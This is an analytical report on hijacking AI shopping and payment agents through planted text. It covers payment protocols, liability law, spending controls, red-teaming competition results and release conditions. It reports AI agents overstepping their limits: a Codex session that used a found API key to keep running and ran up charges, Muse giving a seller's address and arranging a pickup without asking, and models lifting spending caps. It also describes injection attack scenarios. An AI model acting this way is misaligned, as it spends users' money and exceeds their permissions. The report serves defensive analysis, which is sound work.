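Tokens protect the card number, but a hijacker who controls the agent may not need it. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent from its shop in September, complaining that it did not identify itself and seemed to capture customers' credentials, according to The News International's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from checkouts* (2026). Meta says Muse can't see login details or card information, but an agent logged in as a customer can spend money on a saved card without seeing its number.

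Companies have been more cautious about bank accounts. In 2025 OpenAI trained its ChatGPT agent to ask before making purchases and to refuse high-risk tasks such as banking, a spokesperson told Sherwood News. ChatGPT can now connect to accounts at more than 12,000 financial institutions, but the feature is for tracking money, according to Gulf News' *Users can track spending, subscriptions and investments inside ChatGPT*. Schwab and JPMorgan are blocking AI agents, Constantin reports. Agents may pay with cryptocurrency more often, since Stripe promises in *Giving agents the ability to pay* to support stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to a currency such as the dollar.

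Users may not always have to approve every purchase. OpenAI expects them eventually to hand purchases over to their agents entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. According to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026), OpenAI announced in June that it was working with Visa on spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval rules, with Visa handling fraud detection, chargebacks and refunds.

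### One purchase under Google's protocol

In September 2025 Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for recording what a user has authorised an agent to buy. These records, called mandates, carry digital signatures. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the mandate. The check fails if someone has changed the contents. In the 2025 version, a user who is present at the checkout might buy running shoes as follows.

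1. The agent finds a pair and asks the shop for an offer. The shop returns a cart with the item, size, price and delivery terms, and signs it.
2. The user's phone shows the cart on a screen that the agent doesn't control. The user approves it with a fingerprint, and the phone signs it with a key stored in its hardware. The result is a cart mandate.
3. The card network and the bank receive a separate payment mandate, which tells them that an AI agent took part and that the user was present.
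4. The bank checks the payment and may ask the user for further proof before approving it.
5. The shop sends the shoes, and the signed records remain as evidence in case of a dispute.

The shop can check that the user's key signed this exact cart, and the bank can check the amount and the payee. A hijacked agent therefore can't raise the price after the user has approved the cart, redirect the payment or use one approval for a different order. The bank can also treat an agent's purchase differently from a person's.

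But neither the shop nor the bank can tell what the agent read before it chose the shoes. If planted text sent it to a dishonest seller, the seller could sign a genuine cart and the user could approve it. A signed order is evidence that the user authorised the purchase, even if the agent was deceived. The $3 licence scam that Zscaler found could work this way if the fake site passed a payment company's checks on new merchants.

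The protection is weaker when the user is absent. AP2 lets users sign an intent mandate in advance, with instructions such as "buy the licence my program needs, for up to $10". The signature proves that the user set the limit, but the agent decides which licence the program needs, so the scam would satisfy every condition in the mandate.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI developed with Stripe, uses restricted payment tokens. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, a payment provider stores the card and returns a token that works only for one merchant, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry date. A thief can do little with a stolen token, but these limits don't prevent a payment to a fraudulent merchant that the agent has chosen. OpenAI built the protocol for Instant Checkout, a shopping feature that it retired in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the feature was prone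 to errors and that few merchants had adopted it because of OpenAI's fee.

Shops also need to recognise legitimate agents. OpenAI asks them to support Web Bot Auth, which verifies signed requests from automated visitors (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*). These signatures can stop a criminal's bot from posing as ChatGPT, but they can't show whether the real ChatGPT agent is following a stranger's instructions. A shop that relaxes its fraud checks for verified agents might even make a hijack easier.

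### Real losses and demonstrations

Agents have cost people money without any attacker. In September 2026 a reporter for The Information asked Muse, Meta's agent, to book two nights at a Marriott hotel in Santa Monica, California, and described the result in *Meta's Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414*. According to Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), an AI-written summary in French, Muse displayed a message that the payment had failed, although the card had been charged, and made two bookings for the same stay. Hotel staff cancelled one of them, which saved the reporter about $400.

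Asking the user for approval is a poor defence against duplicate payments. If the user believes the first payment failed, approving a second attempt is reasonable. A payment company could do better by holding any second payment for the same amount to the same merchant until someone checks what happened to the first.

A developer lost more to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, after dividing a large image and video job among ten sessions. One session reached the developer's subscription limit and, instead of stopping, wrote scripts that used a service billed by use, with a key it found in a file in its working folder. According to the developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, the scripts made 1,917 requests in one day and ran up a bill of about $453. The developer's card was automatically charged three times, and the July bill came to $812.47 despite the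 $600 limit the developer had set.

Each request cost about 24 cents on average, so a cap on the size of each payment would not have stopped the scripts. The monthly limit also failed, as the bill exceeded it by 35%. OpenAI's systems may have used the limit only to trigger a warning, or may have enforced it late, but either way the developer could not rely on it to cap losses.

An agent can also make a commitment before any money changes hands. In late September, Muse negotiated the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace for Matt Robb, a seller in Toronto. It agreed a price, gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged a pickup without Robb realising, according to *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026). Robb was out, and the buyer left empty-handed after about 20 minutes. Robb had given Muse standing permission to reply to messages but expected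 it to ask again before a visit, according to *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (EconoTimes, 2026). Payment controls would not have helped, because Muse never made a payment.

Larger losses have involved cryptocurrency. In March 2025 an intruder got into the control panel of AIXBT, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, and used it to steal 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000. The intruder broke into ordinary software and did not need to deceive the agent with planted text. In November 2024 a player did persuade an agent called Freysa to release about $47,000, but the money was the prize in a public game in which people paid to try this.

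Other attacks on shopping agents are only demonstrations. *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (SecurityInfoWatch, 2026) reports that Rein Security announced an attack in July 2026 that could let attackers bypass the security controls of a major retailer's AI shopping assistant. Like Zscaler's sandbox payments and the two-cent transfer to a Bunq customer, this attack should not count as a loss.

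None of these cases is a confirmed theft from an ordinary shopper through planted text. This is only weak evidence that such thefts are rare, because most people started using Dots and Muse in the past three months, and a shopper who loses $3 may not notice or may blame the shop.

### Who pays for an unwanted purchase

*Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) describes US legal protections as "murky" when an agent makes a financial mistake. The rules were written for card theft and for purchases customers make themselves, and a deceived agent fits neither case well.

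US federal law limits a credit card customer's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use is unauthorised if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Under a different law, which covers debit cards and electronic bank transfers, a customer who reports a stolen card or access code within two business days can lose up to $50. A later report can raise that to $500, and customers who wait more than 60 days after receiving a statement can lose everything taken after the 60 days.

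Under an exception in the debit rules, if a customer gives someone else the means to use the account, that person's transfers generally count as authorised until the customer tells the bank to stop them. Congress had relatives and employees in mind. A bank could argue that connecting an agent to the account is the same, while a customer could answer that software is not a person and that a stranger was directing it.

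In the EU, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if someone stole or misused the card or login, and all of it if the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The bank has to prove that the customer authorised the payment, and a record that someone used the customer's login may not be enough. For most online payments, the bank's security check must tie the approval to a specific amount and payee.

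A customer who approves a payment to a fraudster has usually authorised it, and EU law has offered little help with such payments. In November 2025 EU negotiators agreed on new rules under which banks would refund customers deceived by someone posing as their bank. These rules would not obviously cover a customer whose agent was deceived by a fake product page.

Chargebacks come mainly from the card networks' own rules. They can help a customer recover a payment they authorised, for instance if the goods never arrived. Cryptocurrency has no equivalent. A company that holds customers' coins may be liable for its own security failures, but it is not ordinarily liable for a transfer that the customer's agent signed.

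| Event | US credit card | EU card or bank account | Cryptocurrency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the card details and uses them elsewhere | Customer owes at most $50 | Bank refunds all but perhaps €50, unless the customer was grossly negligent | Usually lost |
| The user approves an order from a fake shop that the agent chose | Authorised, but open to a dispute over non-delivery | Chargeback possible for a card; a bank transfer is usually lost | Usually lost |
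| Planted text makes the agent buy something within a standing limit | Unclear | Unclear | Usually lost |
| The agent orders the wrong size from an honest shop | Authorised; depends on the shop's returns policy | Authorised; the buyer can cancel most online orders of goods within 14 days | Depends on the shop |

Purchases within a standing limit are the hardest to classify. Suppose planted text makes an agent buy a $200 gift card from an honest shop and send the code to an attacker. The user gave the agent permission to shop, but not to buy a stranger a gift card. The shop delivered what the agent ordered, and the bank followed a valid instruction. The user clearly received no benefit, so under the US credit card rule the outcome depends on whether the agent had authority. A 1999 model law adopted by almost every US state also helps the shop, because it lets software form a binding contract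 without a person reviewing it.

A signed mandate protects shops from people who falsely deny making a purchase, but it may hurt a customer whose agent was deceived, because it gives the bank good evidence against them. Whoever decides a dispute over an agent's purchase should therefore consider what the agent read as well as what the user signed. The company that runs the agent usually has that evidence and is best placed to prevent a repeat, so there is a strong case for it to refund losses when its logs show that planted text caused the purchase. A refund promise would attract some false claims, which the company could limit by capping payments per customer.

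### What each control can do

| Control | What it prevents | Cost in convenience | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | One attack emptying an account | Large purchases need extra steps | Many small payments, or a cap that the agent can change |
| Approval per purchase | Purchases the user would recognise as wrong | The user has to respond each time | The user approves without reading, or sees a misleading description |
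| Approved payees | Payments to an unknown fraudster | The agent can't use a new shop without help | A fraudster sells through an approved marketplace |
| Delay before settlement | Losses that someone notices in time | Urgent purchases have to wait | The shop delivers before the delay ends |
| Separate account | Losses beyond the balance | The user has to keep adding money | Automatic top-ups, or another card within the agent's reach |
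| Remote stop | Further losses after discovery | Legitimate tasks stop halfway | Nobody notices, or the money has already gone |

A spending cap works only if the payment company or bank enforces it, since most models in the Cornell Tech and Yale test lifted caps they could change. Even with an enforced cap of $100 a week, a user can lose $600 to an attack that goes unnoticed for six weeks. If the cap resets every Monday, an attacker can take $100 on Sunday night and another $100 a few minutes later. The payment company or bank can prevent this by checking the total spent over the previous seven days at each purchase.

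A spending cap limits each customer's loss, but losses across many customers can still add up. An attack that hijacked one in 10,000 of 10 million accounts and took $100 from each would steal $100,000. The payment company would need a separate limit on how much money many agents can collectively send to one new merchant.

How well user approval prevents bad purchases depends on what the user sees. Stripe asks Muse's users to approve the transaction total, but as GeekRadar points out, the total can be correct even if the shoes are the wrong size. According to a copy of the guide to Link's tool on browse.sh, a site of instructions for agents, the agent writes at least 100 characters explaining the purchase, and the approval request shows the user that text word for word. A hijacked agent could therefore write a reassuring explanation of a fraudulent order. The screen should put information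 from the payment company first, including the merchant's registered name and whether the user has ever bought anything there. The guide also gives a limit of $500 per request, which applies whatever the agent writes.

People who approve many requests may stop reading them, as Claude Code's users seem to. A payment request that needs a fingerprint probably gets more attention than a request to run a command, though. Suppose users reject 90 of 100 fraudulent orders when they see two requests a week, but only 30 when they see twenty a day. Successful frauds would rise from 10 to 70. Payment companies could keep users attentive by asking only about first-time merchants, unusual amounts and goods that are easy to resell, such as gift cards. However, attackers would learn to target purchases that don't trigger a request.

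A list of approved payees would stop the off-screen licence scam, because a new documentation site would not be on it. The list causes little inconvenience for groceries or regular bills, but it prevents an agent from searching the whole web for the cheapest price and buying from any seller it finds. An approved marketplace may also have thousands of sellers, so the list should name the seller where possible. Since October 2025, euro-area banks have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number for bank transfers. This can expose a false invoice, but not if the fraudster gives the account's real name.

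Delays work best when other people are likely to spot the same attack. In the invented theft through 3,000 agents, $180,000 reached the fraudster before payment companies blocked the account, three hours after the first payment. A four-hour hold on payments to new payees would have saved all of it. A hold is less useful when an agent buys a gift code or a download by card, because the shop may deliver within seconds of the bank's approval, days before it receives the money. Shops could delay delivery, but that wouldn't work for urgent purchases, such as a train ticket for the same afternoon.

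Keeping the agent's money in a separate account is the clearest way to cap the user's losses. A user can lose at most $200 from a prepaid card with $200 on it, as long as automatic top-ups are off and the agent can't reach another source of money. Both conditions failed in the Codex developer's case, where the agent found a working key in a file and the card kept recharging. The user should also log the agent out of shops that have a saved credit card. Prepaid and debit cards may give weaker rights in a dispute than credit cards, so a virtual credit card with a low fixed limit can be a better choice.

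A remote stop helps only after someone has noticed a problem. Muse can keep searching for a gift after the user has closed the app, so the user may not be watching when something goes wrong. Stopping the agent may also leave its work running. The Codex session had written scripts that called the paid service themselves, so the reliable way to stop the spending was to cancel the key. A shopping agent's stop button should therefore close its browser and cancel its unused tokens and pending payments. The company that runs the agent needs the same control for all its users at once. It should be able to turn off payments while leaving searches working, so that staff don't hesitate to act on an uncertain warning.

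## Deciding whether to release before the flaws are known

Even with good payment controls, a company that gives agents to a million people has to expect attackers to hijack some of the agents. Whether it should release the agent depends partly on how much it could learn about its flaws beforehand.

### What companies could have learned earlier

More than a year before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet and Meta launched Muse, a public competition showed how easily people could hijack agents. It was a red-teaming exercise, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it from 8 March to 6 April 2025, and its sponsors included the UK government's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

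*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated settings. The agents had simulated tools, and participants didn't know which model they were attacking. Of about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 (3.4%) got an agent to break its rules. No model withstood the attacks in any setting. In one setting, participants got a shopping agent to buy a gun even though its instructions gave the user's age as 14.

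Planted text succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for requests typed directly to the agent. For forbidden actions, which include unwanted purchases, the figures were 36.8% and 4.2%. These rates are higher than 3.4% because a session could contain many attempts.

The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks against 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. One attack was enough to make a model break its rules in 20% to 60% of settings, and ten were enough in nearly all settings for most models. A lab could have run a similar replay on an unreleased agent in an afternoon.

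*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second competition with a harder task. Participants could only plant text, and in almost every setting an attack counted only if the agent's final answer gave the user no sign that anything had gone wrong. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the attempts were spread evenly across the models, about 100 succeeded against even the most resistant one. Successes continued at a steady rate throughout the competition, so participants were not running out of attacks that worked.

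Published defences did badly against attackers who adapted to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of them, the reported attack success rate had been near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used automated search and more than 500 human participants, and broke most of the defences over 90% of the time. One defence repeats the user's request after the outside text to keep the model on task. Attacks from a standard test set succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but attacks that were refined against it by automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time. On a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every case.

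Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and sometimes let them see a filter's confidence score, so their results don't predict how often criminals will succeed. But they show that a low attack success rate on a fixed set of old attacks is poor evidence of safety. Companies had that warning in October 2025, the month OpenAI released Atlas.

### Results from 2026

Newer models resist known attacks much better than older ones. Labs publish test results in the system card that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, includes a test that Gray Swan built from its competitions. The test uses 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they worked on many models.

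| Model | Attacker succeeds within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company | Not stated | Not stated | 9.2% |
| Most other companies' models | Not stated | Not stated | 24% to 53% |

The averages combine tasks with different attack success rates. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of tests where it controlled a screen, 0.3% of coding tests and none where it only called tools. A shopping agent that clicks through a website is most like the screen-control group, where attacks succeeded most often.

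Anthropic has released two other large models since then. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test but was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some settings. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, also reports progress in Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model for quick, repetitive work.

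Buyers can't easily compare companies because each runs different tests. In VentureBeat's comparison, Anthropic published a 31.5% success rate for attacks on a browser agent without safeguards, while OpenAI published a score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's attacker adapted to the model across 129 browser environments, but OpenAI measured resistance to known attacks in one setting. Google and Meta gave no figure in their model cards. OpenAI later published more for GPT-5.6. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), that model resisted direct injections well but did worse when attacks arrived through tools and outside content.

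### What the tests miss

A fixed test goes out of date quickly. The Decoder reports that when Anthropic released Opus 5, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time on Gray Swan's test. In the September card, the figure for the same model was 4.8%. Gray Swan had added new scenarios and 670 new attacks, but the set-up had also changed, so not all of the increase comes from the new attacks. Still, a company that approved a launch because the rate was 2.0% would have had to reconsider within months.

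The attacks were also written for other models. Anthropic reports results only for models that the competitors never attacked, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than its rivals. This makes the comparison fairer, but criminals will tailor their attacks to whichever agent handles the most money. The 0.1% for Fable 5.1 is therefore a better guide to the first days after release than to a few months later, when attackers have had time to tailor their attacks to it.

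Attacks are also much more likely to succeed when repeated. When Claude Opus 4.6 controlled a screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards, according to VentureBeat. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, eight would have been enough to reach 79%. Some scenarios must therefore have been much harder to break than others, so a single average is a poor guide to which tasks are safe.

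Tests can also exaggerate the danger. In the second competition, participants could read the conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which tool call they had to produce. A criminal who plants text on a web page has to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for attacks that get one turn with the agent. They did not study attacks over several turns, such as planting a false memory and using it days later.

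Some failures appear only when agents deal with several people or with other agents. *Agents of Chaos* describes eleven case studies in which researchers attacked agents through impersonation, social engineering and stored memory. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, got stuck in loops that used up resources, and passed libellous claims to one another. Case studies like these can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but they can't show how common those problems are.

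No test before release can measure how many users will encounter an attack, because that depends on what criminals do once the product exists. An update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that an absence of observed failures in the company's alignment tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

### The case for learning after release

Supporters of early release can point out that real attackers respond to the released product, looking for profitable attacks and changing their methods when the vendor changes its defences. Outsiders found serious flaws in Atlas within days of its launch, although OpenAI had tested it beforehand.

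If outsiders found the flaws within days, a closed test of a few weeks might have found them first. A company can pay skilled people to attack the finished product in a test that uses imitation money, and tell them how its defences work, as Nasr and colleagues recommend. The testers won't try everything criminals would, because a prize of a few thousand dollars attracts less effort than a chance to rob a million people. The test would still let the company fix the flaws that are easiest to find.

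Another argument is that some combinations of tools arise only when customers use the agent. An agent that can connect to 50 services has 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 groups of three. No company can test them all, and customers will add services of their own. The key theft through Cursor, for example, depended on a chain of products that Cursor's maker had little reason to test together.

The company chooses how many connections to offer, though. With ten services there are 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, which automated tests can cover before launch. The company can then add services a few at a time. So the argument justifies learning about rare combinations from users, but not offering every connection at launch.

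Supporters can also point to history. After the Code Red and Nimda worms of 2001, Microsoft halted work on Windows for weeks to train its programmers and search its code for flaws. Banks put chips in payment cards after criminals learned to copy magnetic stripes. In both industries, companies learned from losses which weaknesses mattered, and the losses gave them a reason to pay for fixes.

Card payments are the better comparison for shopping agents, but they support early release only if the companies that can improve the system also bear most of the losses. The American card industry met this condition while it was learning, because a $50 limit on customers' liability left banks and shops to bear most of the cost. A customer whose agent buys something because of planted text has no such clear protection, so the company that released the agent might learn from losses that its customers pay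 for.

Delaying release also has drawbacks. People who want an agent may install an open-source one with fewer safeguards, and those who wait go without the benefits. This is a good reason to release a limited agent early, but it doesn't justify giving that agent the ability to move all the money out of a user's bank account.

There is some evidence that products improve during a limited release. Anthropic first offered Claude's browser extension as a preview and added safeguards afterwards. In Anthropic's own tests on Sonnet 4, an adaptive attacker succeeded 10.7% of the time with the preview's safeguards and 2.0% with the improved ones. The model stayed the same, so the new safeguards must account for nearly all of the fall. But the tests used an in-house attacker and needed no users, so Anthropic might have made the same improvement before the preview. Its figures don't show how much it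 learned from the people who took part.

### The case against

Users who accept a product's terms have not really agreed to be test subjects, because few of them know how much an attack might cost them. A supporter of release could answer that people accept unknown risks whenever they buy a new car or install a new app, and that a clear warning would give them a choice. That answer is convincing if users are told "this agent may be tricked into spending up to $50, which we will refund". A general notice that AI can make mistakes is not enough, because it leaves out the amount at risk and who pays.

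A warning also reaches only the user. An agent that reads someone's inbox handles messages from friends, patients or clients who never chose to use it. They can't switch it off, and a refund to the inbox's owner doesn't help them if their messages leak.

Attackers learn from a release at the same time as the company. They can test an attack privately on their own account until it works, while the company may not see it until it has harmed someone. An agent can also conceal an attack from its user. In 39 of the 41 settings in the second competition, a program checked that the agent had carried out the harmful action, and in 34 a model judged the agent's final answer, including whether it concealed the attack. Users who don't know that anything happened won't complain, so a company that relies on complaints will learn little about these attacks.

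Supporters of early release can point out that holding back one product doesn't stop criminals from learning attack techniques, because they already study other agents, including open-source ones they can run at home. But launching a product gives criminals more reason to use those techniques, because they can then make money by attacking a million agents.

Some losses can't be reversed, such as stolen cryptocurrency or a medical history that an attacker got the agent to email. Better training may make such losses rarer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as much less likely than its recent predecessors to take actions that are hard to reverse. The model could still take them, so a careful company would also want the payment system to block them.

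The last objection is that one attack may work on every copy of an agent. A scam that fools one person may not fool the next, but a million copies of one agent have the same weaknesses, and an attacker can email all their users in an hour. Attacks also spread between products. Dziemian and colleagues found general strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 settings and on several families of models. In the first competition, attacks that beat the more resistant models also tended to work on the weaker ones.

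One advantage of copies is that a company hosting the agent can protect all of them within minutes. Whether this makes up for the shared weakness depends on how quickly staff notice the attack. An email campaign can reach its victims in hours, so a company that takes a week to notice gets little benefit from being able to act in minutes.

The arguments for releasing an agent before its flaws are known are strong when losses are small and the company pays them, but weak when one hijack can ruin someone, so neither side's arguments settle the question for every agent. Estimating the losses makes the difference easier to see.

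### An illustrative estimate

The expected loss from one kind of attack is the product of five numbers:

agents in use × daily chance that an agent meets the attack × success rate × average loss × days until users are protected

All the figures here are invented. Suppose a company has 1,000,000 agents in use, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting the attack on any day. The attack works 20% of the time, the average victim loses $150, and the company takes 30 days to protect its users. Then 100 agents meet the attack each day and it works on 20 of them, so users lose $3,000 a day and $90,000 over the 30 days.

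That is nine cents per user, and many companies would accept it. But the attacker can raise the second number, the daily chance, by buying advertisements, improving the page's search ranking or sending emails. If it rises to 1 in 100, the loss becomes $9 million, even though the agent is no easier to fool than before.

An attacker would have good reason to do this. At a 20% success rate and $150 per victim, each agent that reads the planted text is worth an average of $30 to the attacker, far more than most advertisements cost per visitor. A company that estimates its exposure based on today's web assumes that criminals won't respond to that incentive.

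A $50 cap reduces the average loss per victim from $150 to $50 if every victim would otherwise have lost at least $50. Detecting the attack within a day shortens it from 30 days to one if staff can stop the payments immediately.

| Controls | Chance of meeting the attack: 1 in 10,000 a day | 1 in 100 a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | $90,000 | $9 million |
| $50 cap | $30,000 | $3 million |
| Protection within one day | $3,000 | $300,000 |
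| Both | $1,000 | $100,000 |

With both controls, an attack with a hundred times the exposure costs about as much as the original attack did with neither. Fast detection helps more than the cap in this example, but it is less dependable. A detector may miss a new kind of attack for weeks, while a cap enforced by the bank still applies.

The success rate is the number that testing can improve. Replacing the 20% in the estimate with the 0.1% from Fable 5.1's card would reduce the estimated loss from $90,000 to $450. If attackers adapted and reached 90%, as they did against most of the published defences, it would be $405,000. These two results differ by a factor of 900, so a reviewer should ask for both, not only the one in the company's presentation.

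The average loss can hide very large losses to a few people. Suppose that 99 of every 100 victims lose $50 and the other loses $10,050. The average is still $150. In the first version of the estimate, the attack has 600 victims in 30 days, so six people would lose $10,050 each, which might be a family's savings. Their losses make up two thirds of the total. The company's expected loss per user is nine cents whether losses are equal or concentrated like this, so a decision based only on the average would ignore these six people, whom the $50 cap would protect completely.

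An average over time can also mislead. Because one attack may work on every copy, losses are likely to come all at once. A company might lose nothing for 99 months and $9 million in the next, which also averages $90,000 a month. Any money it sets aside to refund customers has to cover the bad month.

The decision should also take benefits into account. If the agent saves each user ten minutes a month, a million users save about 167,000 hours. Losses of $90,000 come to 54 cents per hour saved, which seems like a good bargain. Losses of $9 million come to $54 per hour, more than many people earn. In both cases, most of the people who save time are not the ones who get robbed, so the bargain is fair to the victims only if someone repays them.

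The estimate leaves out stolen data, which has no obvious price. It also covers only one attack, and several may happen at once. It is mainly useful for showing which number a company relies on when it decides a release is safe.

### Conditions for release

A company can turn these arguments into release conditions and have someone check that they are met before launch. The reviewer could be an internal safety team with the power to delay the release, an outside auditor, or a bank deciding whether to accept the agent's payments. A lab can make a release wait for protections. For example, OpenAI reports that preparing its Astra model for release required stronger safeguards against unauthorised actions, among other things.

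The thresholds here are suggestions, and a reviewer might reasonably choose others.

| Condition | What the reviewer does | Reason to delay the release |
|---|---|---|
| Capped losses | Gives a test agent hostile instructions and tries to spend more than the limit | The agent can raise the limit, avoid it through another account or wait for it to reset |
| Reversible losses | Makes test payments of each kind and tries to get them back | A common kind of payment can't be recovered and nobody has agreed to cover it |
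| Compensation | Reads the refund promise and checks the reserve | The promise excludes planted text, or the reserve covers only an average month |
| Fast detection | Plants harmless attacks without warning the monitoring staff | Staff take more than a day to notice |
| A tested stop | Orders a halt during a busy period and times the last payment | Payments continue after a few minutes, or stopping them also shuts down unrelated work |
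| A funded bounty | Checks the rules, the budget and the staff who read reports | The bounty opens on the day of wide release, or excludes thefts that succeed only occasionally |
| Staged access | Reads the written rule for moving to the next stage | The date of each stage is fixed whatever happens in the previous one |

A few successful trials are weak evidence of a high detection rate. If staff notice ten planted attacks out of ten within a day, the true detection rate could still be as low as about 74%, at 95% confidence. A reviewer would need about 59 successes in a row to be equally confident that the rate is at least 95%. People outside the monitoring team should write the planted attacks.

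The bounty should open while few people have the agent, so that researchers can attack the real product before criminals have much to gain. Special bonuses for new features, like the ones OpenAI plans, would help attract researchers early. The reviewer should also submit a realistic report to see how it is handled, because a large reward is of little use if reports wait for weeks.

Staged access limits the damage from flaws the tests missed. With 10,000 agents in use instead of a million, the $9 million loss would be $90,000. But a first stage without incidents is only weak evidence that the next one will be safe. If 1,000 people use an agent for 30 days and none of them is robbed, the true rate could still be about 1 theft per 10,000 agent-days. At that rate, there would be 100 thefts a day among a million agents, five times as many as in the first version of the estimate.

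Criminals may also ignore a product with 1,000 users and attack it once it has a million. The company therefore has to invite researchers early on to attack agents whose users have agreed to take part. It should expand only after it has fixed the flaws they find and they have tested the agents again. Early users should know the most they could lose and who would repay them, which also answers much of the objection about consent.

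All seven conditions concern the product, and a company can meet them without solving prompt injection. It could meet them for a very limited agent even if one in five injection attempts succeeded against its model. A company with a far more resistant model could still fail them by giving its agent unlimited access to a savings account.

### Three agents

The conditions lead to different decisions for a shopping agent with a $50 limit, an agent with access to a bank account, and an agent that holds a cryptocurrency wallet. The bounty and staged access apply equally to all three.

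| Condition | Shopping agent, $50 limit | Bank account | Crypto wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped losses | Yes, if the card issuer enforces the total | Only if the bank sets a separate limit for the agent | Only by the balance or by rules in the wallet's software |
| Reversible losses | Often, but seldom for gift cards and downloads | Seldom for transfers | No |
| Compensation | Affordable, at no more than $50 a customer | Possibly thousands of dollars a customer | The company would bear the whole loss |
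| Fast detection | Hard for small thefts from separate shops | Needs the bank and the lab to share records | Transfers are public, but the reason for them is not |
| A tested stop | Cancel unused card tokens | The bank withdraws the agent's access | Prevents new transfers but not signed ones |
| Decision | Release in stages | Start without transfers | Small separate wallets only |

#### A shopping agent with a $50 limit

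This agent is the easiest to justify releasing. If the card issuer enforces a total limit of $50 a month, no attack can take more than that from a customer each month. In the pessimistic version of the estimate, 60,000 customers would lose a total of $3 million. That averages $3 for each of the million users, so a company charging $20 a month could repay the losses.

In the worst possible month, an attack would reach every agent and customers would lose $50 million, so a combined limit on payments to new merchants is also essential. The company should exclude gift cards at first, since they are rarely refundable.

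A spending limit does not protect the customer's address, order history or saved passwords, so the reviewer should check what the agent can read and where it can send text. If the agent works in a browser where the user is logged in to everything, the $50 limit covers only a small part of what an attacker could take. In that case, the company should give the agent a separate browser profile before release.

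#### An agent with access to a bank account

A company should decide separately whether to let an agent read transactions and whether to let it move money. Someone who hijacks a read-only agent can't use it to send a payment, but may learn the customer's salary, debts and medical bills. It would be reasonable to release such an agent in stages if it has no way to send data out, for example because it can't open web addresses or write emails in the same session.

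Letting the agent move money is much harder to justify. If an attacker could take $5,000 from the average victim, the estimated loss would be $3 million in the first version and $300 million in the version with higher exposure. A customer who loses that much may also miss a rent payment or go into overdraft. A refund could take two months if the lab and the bank dispute whether the customer authorised the transfer, and it wouldn't undo those consequences.

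A company could still start with payments that are nearly useless to a thief. For example, the agent might pay the electricity bill to a payee that the customer set up with the bank before connecting the agent, with a monthly limit and a day's delay. The bank would have to enforce the choice of payee, the limit and the delay. Wide access to transfers should wait until the bank and the lab have agreed in writing which of them will refund payments that an agent was tricked into making, and have practised together how to stop an attack.

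#### An agent holding a crypto wallet

An agent that can sign transfers from a customer's main wallet fails the most conditions. A single successful attack can take the whole balance for good. Fast detection protects other customers but not the first victims. Even if the model resisted 99.9% of attempts, an attacker could easily keep trying until one worked and emptied a wallet holding $20,000.

If the customer puts $50 in a separate wallet for the agent and keeps the rest where the agent can't reach it, the loss per customer is no larger than with the shopping agent. The company can't recover any of the lost money, so its refund promise has to cover the full amount. As with a prepaid card, the reviewer should check that the wallet doesn't refill automatically and that the agent can't access the main wallet's key.

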